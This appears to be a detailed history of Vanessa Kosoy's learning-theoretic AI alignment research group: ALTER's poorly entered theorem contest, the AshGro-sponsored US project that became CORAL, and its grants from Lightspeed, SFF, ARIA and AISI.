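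The three awards came to $11,500, about six weeks' pay at the $100,000 a year that Kosoy later received. That could not fund much research, but the prize may be why the essay exists. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the contest with *Announcement* in January 2019, a commenter, apparently Kosoy, said that without the prize she would probably not have written the essay, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without a non-trivial theorem, but thought an essay suited this contest.

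Kosoy was praising a prize she had won, and she hedged. Others in the same discussion complained that the prize mostly rewarded work that would have happened anyway. One reader had made the same complaint about the second round's top entry, a 67-page paper that was already in progress. But Kosoy's account is plausible, and another winner told a similar story. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, or someone writing as the author of his winning post, said the post had sat in drafts for months, one-fifth written, and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. Both winners already had their ideas, and the prize gave them a deadline and a reason to write them down.

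### What ALTER asked for

Contestants in the ALTER contest could choose any of eight topics from the agenda, including infra-Bayesian logic, agents that learn while playing against one another, and learning in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was hard to prove or a new and unexpected definition with many natural properties.

ALTER gave four examples of results that would have met this standard when they were new. All four came from Kosoy and Appel's work, and one was a definition from the posts that founded infra-Bayesianism. So the contest asked outsiders for work comparable to that of the theory's inventors. Kosoy's prize-winning essay probably wouldn't have met the standard, since by her own account it wasn't the kind of work that contains a hard theorem.

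The rules barred anyone whom ALTER employed or supported, its board members, the judges, and the judges' close relatives and romantic partners. This was sensible, but it excluded Kosoy, Appel and Weinstein, three of the few people already working on these problems.

Kosoy would pick three finalists herself. Four judges would then score each finalist from 0 to 4 points. ALTER named the judges as Kosoy, Appel, Filan and Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher. ALTER would pay the main prize only if an entry scored at least 12 of the possible 16 points.

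One low score was hard to make up. If a judge gave 1 point, the other three had to give 11 of a possible 12 points. If a judge gave 0, the others all had to give full marks. Two judges could block an entry by giving it 1 point each, because the other two could raise the total only to 10. The AI Alignment Prize, by contrast, had a guaranteed first prize of at least $5,000 in its later rounds, so the best entry would win something even in a weak field.

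### A contest meant to find employees

Kosoy wrote that hiring people to continue the agenda was her "foremost reason" for organising the contest. Winning did not guarantee a job, but if several people wrote the winning entry together, ALTER would probably consider all of them, as far as its money and staff allowed. The position would resemble Weinstein's, with little guidance.

Kosoy did not promise contestants mentorship because she wanted people who could work with little guidance, and she thought a contest would help identify them. She still expected to comment on well-written research proposals, and she and Appel often answered technical questions on a chat server. In the 2019 discussion of the AI Alignment Prize, a commenter who was apparently Kosoy had offered about four hours a week to mentor newcomers, especially newcomers to her own agenda, and asked how to let them know.

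Weinstein's appointment led ALTER to change its position on guidance while the contest was still open, but the contest continued to select for people who could work without guidance.

### One entry

After the contest closed on 1 October 2023, a reader asked whether anyone had entered. Kosoy replied that there had been one submission, which was not good enough to merit the prize.

This was presumably the entry that a forum user called Lorxus posted the day before the deadline. That August, Lorxus, a self-described mathematician, had published *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a 28-page rewrite of the theory's basics, and invited comments, corrections and job offers. If the entry was theirs, the contest reached at least one person of the kind Kosoy hoped to find, a mathematician who had learned the theory independently and wanted work. The rules kept scores private, so outsiders can't tell how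 close the entry came.

The contest therefore failed at its main purpose, which was to find people for ALTER to hire, and it produced no result that met ALTER's standard. The count of one leaves out anyone who read the rules and gave up at once, and anyone who spent months on a theorem they could not prove. Each group would be a sign of a different problem. The low turnout is also weak evidence about whether the agenda is worth pursuing, because a good research problem can easily go a year without a solution from outside.

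### Why so few people entered

Contestants had more than a year, and one reader praised ALTER for announcing the contest so far ahead. Prizes of this size have attracted entries to other contests. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered first prizes of the same amount for essays on when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be, and received 135 submissions. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives entry numbers for the AI Alignment Prize and for the ELK prize, which sought ways to make an AI reveal what it knows.

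| Contest | What entrants had to produce | Prize money | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | New ideas about alignment | $15,000 among 6 winners | About 40 |
| AI Alignment Prize, third round | New ideas about alignment | $10,000 between 2 winners | 12 |
| ELK prize | Proposals for one alignment problem | $274,000 among 32 winners | 197 |
| Open Philanthropy's essay contest | An essay on AI timelines or risk | Two first prizes of $50,000, and smaller prizes | 135 |
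| ALTER contest | A hard theorem or an unexpected definition | $50,000 or nothing | 1 |

The other contests were open to anyone with a good argument or idea, whereas ALTER's required research-level mathematics in a field with very few researchers. Open Philanthropy was also much better known than ALTER. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the high standard from that of the small pool of people who could meet it, though both probably mattered. One reader of ALTER's announcement wrote that they were excited to see the contest but "far from good enough" to contribute anything meaningful.

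In 2019, an organiser of the AI Alignment Prize argued that nobody would do good safety research just for a chance at $5,000. He thought a prize ten times as large would mostly attract bad entries. ALTER later offered $50,000 and received almost no entries.

Even $50,000 was a poor bet for someone who needed an income. The lowest salary in ALTER's 2022 job advertisement was $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. If a mathematician needed six months of full-time work to learn the theory and prove a theorem, they would need a 60 per cent chance of winning to match that salary on average. If the work took a year, even a certain win would pay less than the job. A win might also lead to a post at ALTER, but the FTX collapse had left ALTER short of money for one.

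ALTER's own hiring is the closest comparison. In 2022 it advertised a job on the same forums and found Weinstein in about two months, whereas the contest was open for a year and attracted no suitable researcher. The job required evidence of ability and paid from the start, while the contest paid only for a finished result. Payment on success is therefore a likely reason for the low turnout, though one hire is weak evidence. Weinstein may have been the only suitable person looking for such work, and he could not enter the contest once ALTER employed him.

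The difficulty of the source texts probably also put some people off. In the introduction to their rewrite, Lorxus complained that the notation in the original posts was often unclear, unintuitive or missing. A reader replied that they had repeatedly given up on explanations of the theory, and asked whether they would have to learn topology and measure theory first. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some of the eight topics did not depend on infra-Bayesianism. A specialist in reinforcement learning could have worked on irreversible mistakes without reading those posts, but no such entry arrived.

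More guidance might have helped people who had the ability but not the background. The contest didn't test this directly, since everyone entered on the same terms. In the 2019 discussion, one participant concluded that beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes contest, and suggested paying people steadily for studying and mentoring.

General evidence on research prizes also suggests that ALTER had chosen a difficult case. In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked into much larger prizes for alignment. It noted that successful prizes have often been for engineering problems with a clear end point, such as finding a ship's longitude at sea, and suggested that prizes might suit experimental work better than alignment theory. It also pointed out that a salary secures close to full-time work, while a prize may attract only a few hours of optional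 attention. The reviewer had spent about 16 hours on the question and had no other experience with prizes, so these points are reasonable but tentative.

ALTER's contest mostly listed areas of research, whereas the Millennium Prize Problems are seven specific questions, and mathematicians know in advance what would count as an answer. ALTER's contestants had to find a theorem worth proving, prove it, and hope the judges considered it difficult enough. Infra-Bayesianism was also still mainly a series of forum posts, and organisers of earlier AI safety contests had told Rethink Priorities that people were much more likely to enter when a topic belonged to mainstream research. This suggested waiting to hold a contest until a well-cited paper had formalised the topic.

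A much smaller contest on the same theory had a better result. In spring 2023, a forum user offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and others added $980. In *$500 Bounty/Contest*, the sponsor reserved the right to divide the money as they saw fit and warned that $500 was probably too little for the effort involved. According to *Result Of The Bounty/Contest To Explain Infra-Bayes*, no entry did exactly what the sponsor had asked, but the sponsor still paid David Matolcsi $1,110, or 75 per cent of the pool, for a non-technical introduction that made the main ideas clear. By contrast, an entry that scored 11 points out of 16 under ALTER's rules would have earned nothing.

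## The US project under a fiscal sponsor

In mid-2023 ALTER was still looking for another mathematician to work with Kosoy. By the end of the year Gergely Szucs, whom Kosoy had mentored as a MATS scholar, had taken up the work. He was hired by a new project in the United States rather than by ALTER, and AshGro was the project's fiscal sponsor. ALTER described the project as independent and said that ALTER was supporting its work.

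### Why an Israeli nonprofit wanted an American project

The one reason ALTER gave for the project was that it would pay for learning-theoretic work outside Israel. This had been possible in principle before, since Weinstein's job had been open to people in most parts of the world. But an employer with staff abroad has to deal with foreign payroll and tax rules, and ALTER was a small organisation with little money for administration. AshGro works with projects in most countries and handles their accounts and human resources.

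ALTER's trouble receiving foreign grants through its bank may have been another reason, although ALTER did not say so. An American charity could receive a grant and pay a researcher without the money passing through Israel.

The project also let donors fund the mathematics alone, whereas a general gift to ALTER might have gone to salt iodization. In late 2024, ALTER received nothing in SFF's main round, and ALTER (2024) reported two of the comments it had received. One grantor found generalist organisations with several priorities harder to evaluate. Another said Israel was not a priority country, which ALTER thought was a slight misunderstanding, since its policy work was almost all international. These comments came a year too late to explain why the project began, but they suggest that a single-purpose American project was easier to fund.

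Kosoy and Manheim could have founded an American charity, but AshGro describes that as complex, expensive and often not worth it for a small project. It recommends sponsorship for AI safety projects that are funded mainly by grants and may be temporary, a description that fits this project well. On a grant of $316,900, AshGro's usual fee of 5 to 10 per cent would be about $16,000 to $32,000, probably less than hiring someone to do the same administration would cost.

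AshGro was very new. Its revenue was $75,031 in 2022, $2.1 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, a profile compiled from US tax filings.

### Who employed, managed and directed

As sponsor, AshGro held the project's money, employed its staff and signed its contracts, including one with the British government in 2024.

Kosoy set the research direction and managed the researchers from Israel, but AshGro did not pay her. She first lived on the stipend that the LTFF and MIRI shared, and from 2024 ALTER employed her. ALTER also provided administrative help and a little of Manheim's time.

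This differs slightly from the arrangement AshGro describes, in which the project's leader becomes an AshGro employee. AshGro employed Szucs and ran his payroll but could not judge his proofs, and his research manager worked for someone else. That may have made no practical difference in such a small group, where everyone knew each other. It would matter more if a researcher and Kosoy fell out, because AshGro had the power to end the job.

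The project was legally independent of ALTER, but less so in practice. Kosoy sat on ALTER's board, and in a May 2024 update ALTER still wrote of "our US-based work", though it explained further down that the work was not part of ALTER and that the two were separating more fully.

### One project, several names

ALTER's first announcement gave the project no name. The May 2024 update called it "ALTER-US" and described it as a sister project.

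The donation site Every.org has listed the project as the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, which shares its initials with the Israeli nonprofit but not the words they stand for. Another version of the page drops "Affiliate" and calls it the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*. Both versions use the same one-sentence description, which says the project supports researchers who pursue learning-theoretic alignment. The project may have dropped the A to avoid confusion with the nonprofit, but neither version is dated, so it is unclear which name came first.

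Kosoy used the name CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, when she asked for money to hire a third researcher. Unlike the earlier names, which referred to ways of employing people, CORAL refers to the research group itself. Appel, whom ALTER-US had hired, stayed on under the new name, and Kosoy's request lists the two of them as the CORAL team.

### The donor-lottery money

The project's first known income was the lottery money that ALTER had secured to replace the FTX grant. Kosoy later said that the lottery was managed by Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many effective altruism projects.

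Tax filings give a rough idea of how large the undisclosed sum could have been. Grantable lists two payments from the American charity to AshGro for "research and collaboration on AI alignment", $150,000 in 2023 and $658,705 in 2024. If the lottery money came by this route and all of it arrived in 2023, it was at most $150,000. But AshGro housed other alignment projects, and Effective Ventures also held the LTFF's money, so either payment could include grants unrelated to Kosoy. The British charity could also have made a payment, which American filings would not list.

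Small donors cannot have contributed much through the donation page, because Every.org passed on $92,898 to AshGro over the two years for all of AshGro's projects combined.

### The $339,900 award

The larger sum came from two grant rounds that ran at the same time in 2023. Lightspeed Grants took applications until 6 July. Each of its evaluators estimated how much value a project would create at different levels of funding, and the funders then reviewed the reasoning. SFF ran its own round with a different group of evaluators. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the largest funder of both rounds.

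Many organisations had applied to both rounds, so the organisers settled the Lightspeed amounts first to avoid overfunding anyone by accident (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). SFF's evaluators and funders then decided how much each applicant should get in total, and SFF recommended the difference. Timaeus, another research group that AshGro sponsored, got $29,400 from Lightspeed and a further $426,000 through SFF.

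According to ALTER, Lightspeed gave it $316,900 for learning-theoretic and mathematical alignment research, and SFF added $23,000. SFF's published record has the same total but divides it differently.

| | ALTER's account | SFF's record |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $339,900 | $339,900 |
| Through Lightspeed | $316,900 | $339,900, in instalments of $316,900 and $23,000 |
| Through SFF | $23,000 | $0 |
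| Purpose | Lightspeed's part for learning theory; SFF's part for general expenses, then learning theory | General support |
| Recipient | ALTER | ALTER |

The disagreement over the $23,000 is minor. SFF attributes the whole award to Tallinn, and it is the better authority on which of its channels the money went through. The two accounts of the purpose differ more, because "general support" would have let ALTER spend the whole sum on any of its work. ALTER's account is more believable. SFF wrote "general support" for every grant in the list whose purpose it gave, so the phrase was probably a default. ALTER also had no reason to invent a condition that limited its own spending.

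The award therefore left ALTER with two decisions. One was how much of the money to keep for learning theory in Israel and how much to give to the American project. Lightspeed's condition concerned the subject of the research, not the country, and the money was due to ALTER although Szucs worked for AshGro. At the end of 2023 ALTER was still deciding, and it was considering whether to recommend that Lightcone, the organisation behind Lightspeed Grants, direct part of the grant to the American project.

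The other decision was about ALTER's own running costs. By ALTER's account, SFF had wanted to cover general expenses first and learning theory second. Applying that order to the whole $339,900 would have put ALTER's office and staff before any mathematics, but 93 per cent of the money was restricted to mathematics, which left at most $23,000 for everything else. ALTER seems to have kept to the restriction, because it reported in May 2024 that the combined grant had left its core work not fully funded for the year. Raising money for mathematics may even have reduced ALTER's general funding, since SFF counted the Lightspeed grant towards its total.

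ALTER's later updates do not give the final split between Israel and the United States. AshGro's tax filings do not show it either, because they list income by funder, not by project.

### Szucs and Appel

Szucs's first task was to finish a project on infra-Bayesian physicalism, the branch of the theory that deals with the way AIXI judges simplicity from its own viewpoint. Hypotheses in this branch describe the physical world and the computations within it, and the agent must work out where in that world its own program is running. By May 2024 Szucs had published a post that applied the idea to the interpretation of quantum physics.

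Szucs's tentative next project was to prove regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, possibly using the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how hard it is to learn while acting. It takes the reward a learner gives up by choosing an action and subtracts a credit for what the action reveals about which hypothesis is true. A slot machine with poor expected winnings can still be a good choice if the gambler learns a lot about the other machines from one pull. If the learner can keep this difference low even under the least favourable hypothesis, its total losses while learning stay limited. ALTER did not report whether Szucs pursued the project. In 2025, Appel presented the group's paper on regret bounds at COLT, a learning theory conference.

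The project hired Appel in the first half of 2024. ALTER announced this in the same sentence as MIRI's move away from mathematical research, which suggests that the project was replacing support from MIRI, though ALTER did not say that MIRI had been paying him. It did not describe his duties at the time. By mid-2025 he and Kosoy were developing compositional learning theory, a theory of how a learner can take advantage of a world built from parts that recur in different combinations.

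Both hires followed the lesson ALTER had drawn from Weinstein's time, to take people on only when their plans were concrete. Szucs had already worked with Kosoy, and Appel had helped to invent the theory, so neither needed a year to learn it. The drawback is that the project drew on people Kosoy already knew. ALTER had meanwhile collected well over 100 responses to a form for people interested in mathematical alignment and had begun putting some of them in touch with one another, but it reported no hires from that list. Filling in a form takes minutes, and the recent contest had shown that few people would go on to attempt a theorem.

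Szucs had left by mid-2025 to pursue interests that ALTER described as "unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment", reducing the team from three researchers to two. He may have left some months earlier, because Kosoy counted only herself and Appel in her request for a third researcher, which was online by April 2025. He therefore stayed for two years at most. ALTER did not blame funding or management for his departure, and he might have left a better-funded employer too.

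### A year of money at a time

The researchers still depended on short grants, although AshGro could spare them paperwork. CORAL and Kosoy together spent about $400,000 in the year before her request. At that rate, the Lightspeed grant would have lasted between nine and ten months, even if all of it had gone to the group. She asked for about one year of a researcher's salary, employment costs and conference travel. A new researcher would have spent much of that year in training, which Kosoy now planned to provide, and would then have needed another grant.

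The project also had no full-time manager. ALTER (2023) had hoped to hire a research manager but could not yet afford one. It had also hoped to run an internship programme and academic workshops for the agenda. None of its later updates reports that anyone filled the manager's post. Management stayed with Kosoy, who was also doing research and preparing to mentor trainees, and with Manheim, who was running ALTER and consulting for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. MATS's *Vanessa Kosoy* lists her as both research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER.

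Kosoy wrote in her request that she might find nobody suitable to hire as a third researcher, that the person she hired might lack the skill, or that the research direction might not work out. The request raised no money on Manifund.

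## The UK government contract and the separation of CORAL

In September 2024 the British research agency ARIA agreed to pay £345,117, or about $460,000 at the time, for a year of Kosoy's research. This was the largest of the group's awards whose amounts are public. By July 2025, ALTER was describing the group as a separate organisation.

### What ARIA wanted to build

The money came from Safeguarded AI, a programme that the software engineer David Dalrymple launched at ARIA. He wanted mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), sets out the original plan. People and AI systems would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and state how much risk of harm they would accept. An AI system would then design a controller for the grid and write a proof that the controller keeps the risk within that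 limit. A simpler program would check the proof. Users would have to trust the checker and the model of the grid, but not the AI system.

ARIA funded Kosoy under the programme's theory strand, TA1.1, which was to design a language for writing such models, limits and proofs. ARIA lists 22 projects in the strand, most of them at British universities. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Kosoy's project is titled "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety".

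Infra-Bayesianism overlapped with this plan because both use sets of probability distributions. ARIA wanted each guarantee to hold for every model in a class, since a single probability can express more confidence than anyone has. The call described convex sets of distributions, meaning sets that contain every mixture of their members, as "an elegant baseline" for combining chance with uncertainty that has no assigned probabilities.

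Suppose engineers know only that a backup generator will fail with a probability between 1 and 3 per cent, and the acceptable limit is 2 per cent. A single estimate of 2 per cent would meet the limit, but the range does not, because the true probability could be 3 per cent. If an infra-Bayesian agent earns a reward of 1 when the generator works and 0 when it fails, its expected reward is between 0.97 and 0.99, and it plans for 0.97. A proven minimum for the expected reward therefore also gives a maximum for the probability of failure.

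Kosoy's research only partly fit the programme, because she studies agents that learn about the world from experience, whereas ARIA wanted people to write the models with help from AI systems. ARIA told applicants that this part of the programme did not need new work on machine learning. ARIA's project list gives only the title of Kosoy's project, so outsiders can't tell which theorems she promised or how she meant to connect them to ARIA's language.

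### The award and its conditions

ARIA and AshGro signed their agreement on 23 September 2024, nearly four months after applications closed on 28 May, according to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024). The FTX Future Fund, by comparison, had usually approved regrants within 72 hours. In May, ALTER had already mentioned new money from ARIA, although ARIA had not yet chosen any projects for the strand. There may have been an earlier, smaller agreement, or ALTER may have been referring to money it expected.

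ARIA had no funding limit for a single project. It had planned to spend up to £3.5 million on 10 to 16 awards in the strand's first year, but ended up with more projects. AshGro's award was the third largest of about 20 one-year awards that ARIA signed for Safeguarded AI that quarter. Only the University of Birmingham and the British arm of Topos, a mathematics institute, received more.

Private funders had mostly backed Kosoy's agenda as a whole, but ARIA wanted work on a particular problem. Applicants had to list the results that would count as success, preferably as theorems precise enough for a computer to check. They also had to explain how the work differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money. Applicants outside Britain had to show that the research would benefit the country, and ARIA compared their proposals with the next best British one. These conditions applied to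 the proposal because AshGro is American and Kosoy works in Israel.

Once the work began, teams had to report on progress and costs and meet the other theory teams every quarter, though ARIA promised to keep the reporting "light touch". Twice a year, ARIA planned to survey all the teams confidentially about how well each one collaborated, and it would consider whether other teams were using a project's results. This was a demanding test for infra-Bayesianism, which several interested mathematicians had given up trying to read, but the programme also gave Kosoy regular access to about twenty teams with the training to understand it.

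Kosoy usually changes a mathematical model when it no longer fits the concern that motivated it. ARIA acknowledged in its call that a theoretical problem may turn out to be the wrong one, so its terms allowed such changes, but she would have to discuss a change of direction with Dalrymple first. ARIA also required teams to publish their written results under an open licence. This made little difference to the group, which already posted most of its work on public forums.

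The Survival and Flourishing Fund required much less of CORAL than ARIA did. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $140,000 for CORAL as general support and mentions no deadline, theorem or quarterly meeting. CORAL could presumably spend this money on whatever Kosoy thought most useful, including work outside ARIA's programme.

Contract money and grant money also arrive at different times. ARIA paid AshGro £28,458 on 12 December 2024, eleven weeks after the agreement. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists another £93,072 on 30 January 2025, and ARIA paid £104,405 on 11 June. These payments total about £226,000, or two-thirds of the award, after nearly nine months. ARIA publishes its payments of more than £25,000, so smaller ones may be missing, but the timing suggests that AshGro did the work first and billed for it later. If so, somebody had to cover the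 salaries in the meantime, which isn't necessary when a foundation pays the whole grant at the start.

Part of the award also went to administration. AshGro's usual fee on this award would be between £17,000 and £35,000, and ALTER received an undisclosed amount for its overheads.

### From ARIA to Kosoy

ALTER explained the arrangement at the end of 2024. ARIA's agreement was with AshGro, which hired ALTER as a subcontractor. ALTER used the money to employ Kosoy and to pay for a little of Manheim's time as a manager. As principal investigator, Kosoy was responsible for the research and managed the American team that AshGro employed.

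ALTER was thus AshGro's subcontractor, while an ALTER employee directed the work of AshGro's staff. ARIA's project list omits AshGro and gives ALTER as Kosoy's institution. ARIA calls the award a grant, and ALTER calls it a contract. ARIA said in its funding call that it expected to use its standard grant agreement, so "grant" is probably the legally correct term, but "contract" is understandable because the award came with an agreed scope of work and quarterly cost reports.

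ALTER did not explain why the money took this route. One likely reason is that AshGro already employed the other researchers. ARIA also discouraged joint proposals from more than one institution, and with a subcontract it had to deal with only one recipient.

The arrangement was risky for ALTER. If ARIA had stopped paying, AshGro could have ended the subcontract, but ALTER would still have been Kosoy's employer, with little money in reserve.

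### ALTER's shortage of money

ALTER reported that it ended 2024 with "minimal runway", meaning it would soon run out of money without new income. It had hoped SFF would pay for the part of its budget that contracts did not cover. SFF gave it a small "speculation grant", an advance made before SFF finishes comparing applicants, and then nothing in the main round.

Two contracts, the ARIA work and a project for RAND, covered most of ALTER's budget until September 2025 and made up almost all of its expected income for that year. ALTER did not know whether either would continue after October.

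ALTER had originally looked for contracts partly because it could spend the income more freely. Charities cannot spend many of their grants on lobbying, and ALTER wanted to keep a lobbyist for its campaign in the Israeli parliament to add iodine to salt. In mid-2025, ALTER said that its income from RAND and ARIA was unrestricted and allowed it to do such work. The British award from ARIA, given for the mathematics of AI, may therefore have made a small contribution to the campaign.

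The shortage eased in 2025, when Open Philanthropy and two SFF grantors paid for ALTER's work on AI policy. By the end of that year, ALTER had enough money for its basic work through most of 2026 and was looking for donations that SFF would match. By mid-2026, ALTER's work for RAND had ended, and it expected to have money until the end of 2028 if it could complete some new grants.

### How the group separated from ALTER

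The separation took more than a year. ALTER wrote in May 2024 that it and the American project were separating more fully, and at the end of that year it said the work was still "being separated". In July 2025 it announced that Kosoy and her team were "now a separate organization" with new and additional funding. Its next update, at the end of 2025, had one line on Kosoy's research and referred readers to CORAL for details.

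These updates describe the separation without giving a reason for it. The SFF grantors' complaints in 2024 about ALTER's many priorities and its location can't have started the process, because ALTER reported them more than six months after it had written that it and CORAL were separating. The grantors were also commenting on ALTER as a whole, not on the mathematics specifically. A separate CORAL would have addressed only the complaint about priorities, since Kosoy continued to work from Israel.

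ALTER's 2025 grants were restricted to AI policy, so it could not use them to support the mathematicians between awards. This gave CORAL a good reason to raise its own money, but the restriction came later still, when the separation was nearly complete. The separation could even have led to the restriction, because once the mathematics had moved elsewhere, AI policy was most of what ALTER had to offer a funder.

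ALTER also had a financial reason to keep the group. In late 2024, ARIA's money was one of ALTER's two main sources of income and one of the few it could spend freely. Separating completely from the group would have cost ALTER that income when it could least afford to lose it, which may be why Kosoy's salary continued to come through ALTER.

The separation most likely made official a split that had already happened. By the autumn of 2024 AshGro held the ARIA agreement and employed everyone on the team except Kosoy. ALTER had turned mainly to AI policy. Manheim was helping to write an international standard on human oversight of AI and advising on the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. He had little reason to manage a mathematical research group, and Kosoy gained little from applying for funding jointly with ALTER's campaign for iodised salt.

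In its 2025 round, SFF considered the two organisations separately and recommended $140,000 for CORAL and $82,000 for ALTER. CORAL's total included a $50,000 speculation grant. ALTER's consisted of a $60,000 speculation grant and a $22,000 matching pledge, which SFF's funder would pay only if other donors also gave. Two years earlier, ALTER had received a single award for all its work and had to decide how much should go to the American project.

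It is harder to say whether the separation raised more money. The 2025 round was unusually generous, with SFF recommending about $34 million in total after expecting $10 million to $20 million. ALTER also did better than in 2024, even though it was still as general and as Israeli an organization as before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates that ALTER would have received another $260,000 if the budget had been $15 million larger.

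The evaluators also included people who knew Kosoy's work. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI, which had paid her for years, were on the panel, as was Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped run the prize she won in 2018. SFF does not publish how each evaluator rated CORAL.

CORAL is also less separate than ALTER's phrase suggests. It has its own name, website and funders, but no charity of its own, so SFF sent its grant to AshGro. In mid-2026 ALTER still employed Kosoy and did some of CORAL's administration.

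### The request for a third researcher

While the ARIA award was running, Kosoy asked donors on Manifund to pay for a third researcher. Her request is undated but was online by April 2025. She mentions money from ARIA in it, so she must have written it after the agreement of September 2024, unless ARIA had made an earlier award.

The size of the team narrows the date further. Kosoy listed only herself and Appel, which suggests that Szucs had already left. ALTER did not mention his departure in its report at the end of 2024 but announced it in its next update, so he was probably still there at the end of 2024. Early 2025 is therefore the most likely date.

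This date also fits the budget. Kosoy put the past year's spending at about $400,000, from five sources. ARIA's award alone was worth more than that, so the year's spending can have included only part of it. ARIA's listed payments came to about £121,500, or roughly $150,000, by the end of January 2025. If Kosoy was writing soon afterwards, ARIA was already providing more than a third of the group's money.

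The request raised no money and drew no comments. This probably had more to do with Manifund than with the agenda. Kosoy had no candidate to present, so donors would have had to fund an unknown person to work on a theory that few of them could assess. SFF's panel, which had more time and information, recommended a substantial grant the same year. At the salaries ALTER had advertised in 2022, $140,000 could have paid one researcher for about a year, or for more than two years at the bottom of the range, before other costs.

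ALTER's later reports do not name a third employee. In mid-2025 Kosoy and Appel were working with a trainee and an outside collaborator. ALTER wrote at the end of the year that Kosoy was doing research "with several others", and in mid-2026 it referred to her "research team". Neither report says how many of these people CORAL employed.

### ARIA's change of plan and the money to 2027

ARIA's funding for the theory strand was due to end in September 2025. Teams could apply for a second year, but ARIA had set aside only £1.9 million for it, just over half the first year's budget. ARIA also planned to move from exploration to a single solution, with one team leading the writing of a common definition of the language. A group with its own agenda was less likely to fit that plan.

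Late in 2025, ARIA dropped a plan within its Safeguarded AI programme to give £18 million to a new nonprofit that would build AI systems able to use the programme's language. General AI systems had improved so quickly that specialised ones no longer seemed worth building. ARIA says on its programme page that it will put more effort into the mathematical tools and test them mainly in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has become a technical adviser. The updated plan of May 2026 is about fleets of AI agents that write software and prove it correct.

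These changes probably did not end Kosoy's project. ARIA said its contracts with the theory and tools teams would continue unchanged, and Kosoy's twelve months should have finished before ARIA dropped the AI systems. ARIA lists "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" as closed, along with about a third of the strand's projects, while the rest are still active. Kosoy may not have applied for a second year, or ARIA may have turned her down.

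According to ALTER's mid-2026 update, CORAL nevertheless had funding until about the end of 2027 from "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

| Funder | When | Sum | Received through |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | September 2024, for 12 months | £345,117 | AshGro, with ALTER as subcontractor |
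| Donors on Manifund | Probably early 2025 | $0 | None |
| SFF | 2025 | $140,000 | AshGro |
| AISI and ARIA | To about the end of 2027 | Not public | ALTER, for Kosoy's salary; not stated for the rest |
| Open Philanthropy | To about the end of 2027 | Not public | ALTER, for Kosoy's salary; not stated for the rest |

ALTER's "AISI / ARIA" most likely refers to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI runs and ARIA helps finance. That would explain how ARIA could still be supporting CORAL after closing its own project with Kosoy. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The three winners it describes do not include CORAL, but it lists learning theory among the fields the funded projects cover.

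CORAL's newer work fits this fund better than it fit ARIA's language. AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for research on how training and a system's built-in tendencies affect its behaviour in situations it has not met before. In her Manifund request, Kosoy hoped compositional learning theory, which she and Appel were developing, might explain these effects in deep learning.

If CORAL did win one of these awards, it could be large, since AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers up to £1 million. According to the same page, AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer more academic grants. However, when AISI announced the 60 winners, it promised a new round that summer. CORAL will need to renew or replace the money before the end of 2027, and it may not qualify for academic grants because it isn't a university.

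In the year before the Manifund request, MIRI and the LTFF had supported Kosoy directly, so some of her income did not depend on the group's grants. By mid-2026 her salary came through ALTER from the funding for CORAL, so a funding gap after 2027 would affect both her and her staff.

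## Mentoring in MATS and the writing of teaching material

Szucs, the first mathematician the US project hired, had trained with Kosoy in MATS. The programme let Kosoy work with newcomers for some months, with outside funding, before anyone had to offer them a job. But a scholar who spends those months working out what the theory means has no time left to add to it, so the mentoring depended on explaining infra-Bayesianism well.

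### How Kosoy chose and taught scholars

MATS, short for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative as SERI MATS. *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) lists seminars, workshops and a research project with a mentor for the cohort that started in late 2022. By summer 2026, according to MATS, the programme lasted 12 weeks and came with a $15,000 stipend, housing, an office in Berkeley or London and $12,000 for computing. The stipend works out at $65,000 a year, slightly more than the lowest salary in ALTER's 2022 job advertisement. Someone proving theorems would have little use for the computing money. Kosoy's scholars came earlier and may have had different terms.

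Kosoy wanted people who had proved difficult theorems of their own and could turn a vague idea into a precise problem. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, the page for her track, lists the background she looked for, including probability, the theory of computation, topology and functional analysis. It also links applicants to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism.

Applicants also had to solve a set of mathematical problems, at least three in autumn 2023. After the deadline, one reader wrote that they could probably put together tedious proofs for two of them but had no idea how to approach the third, and asked what skill the questions tested. Taking such a test is much less demanding than entering ALTER's contest was, because it takes far less time than proving a new theorem and a good attempt can lead to a paid place.

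Kosoy held a one-hour group video call with her scholars each week. Between meetings, she usually answered messages within a day or two and gave detailed comments on drafts. This still took a modest amount of her time, but it gave the scholars more structure than ALTER had promised in the job Weinstein took.

### The winter 2022 cohort

Szucs, who posts as "Yegreg", worked on two projects. One was a formal language for writing hypotheses, which he and at least one co-author described in *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023). An infra-Bayesian version of AIXI would need its own measure of simplicity, and Kosoy had suggested using the length of a hypothesis in a suitable logic.

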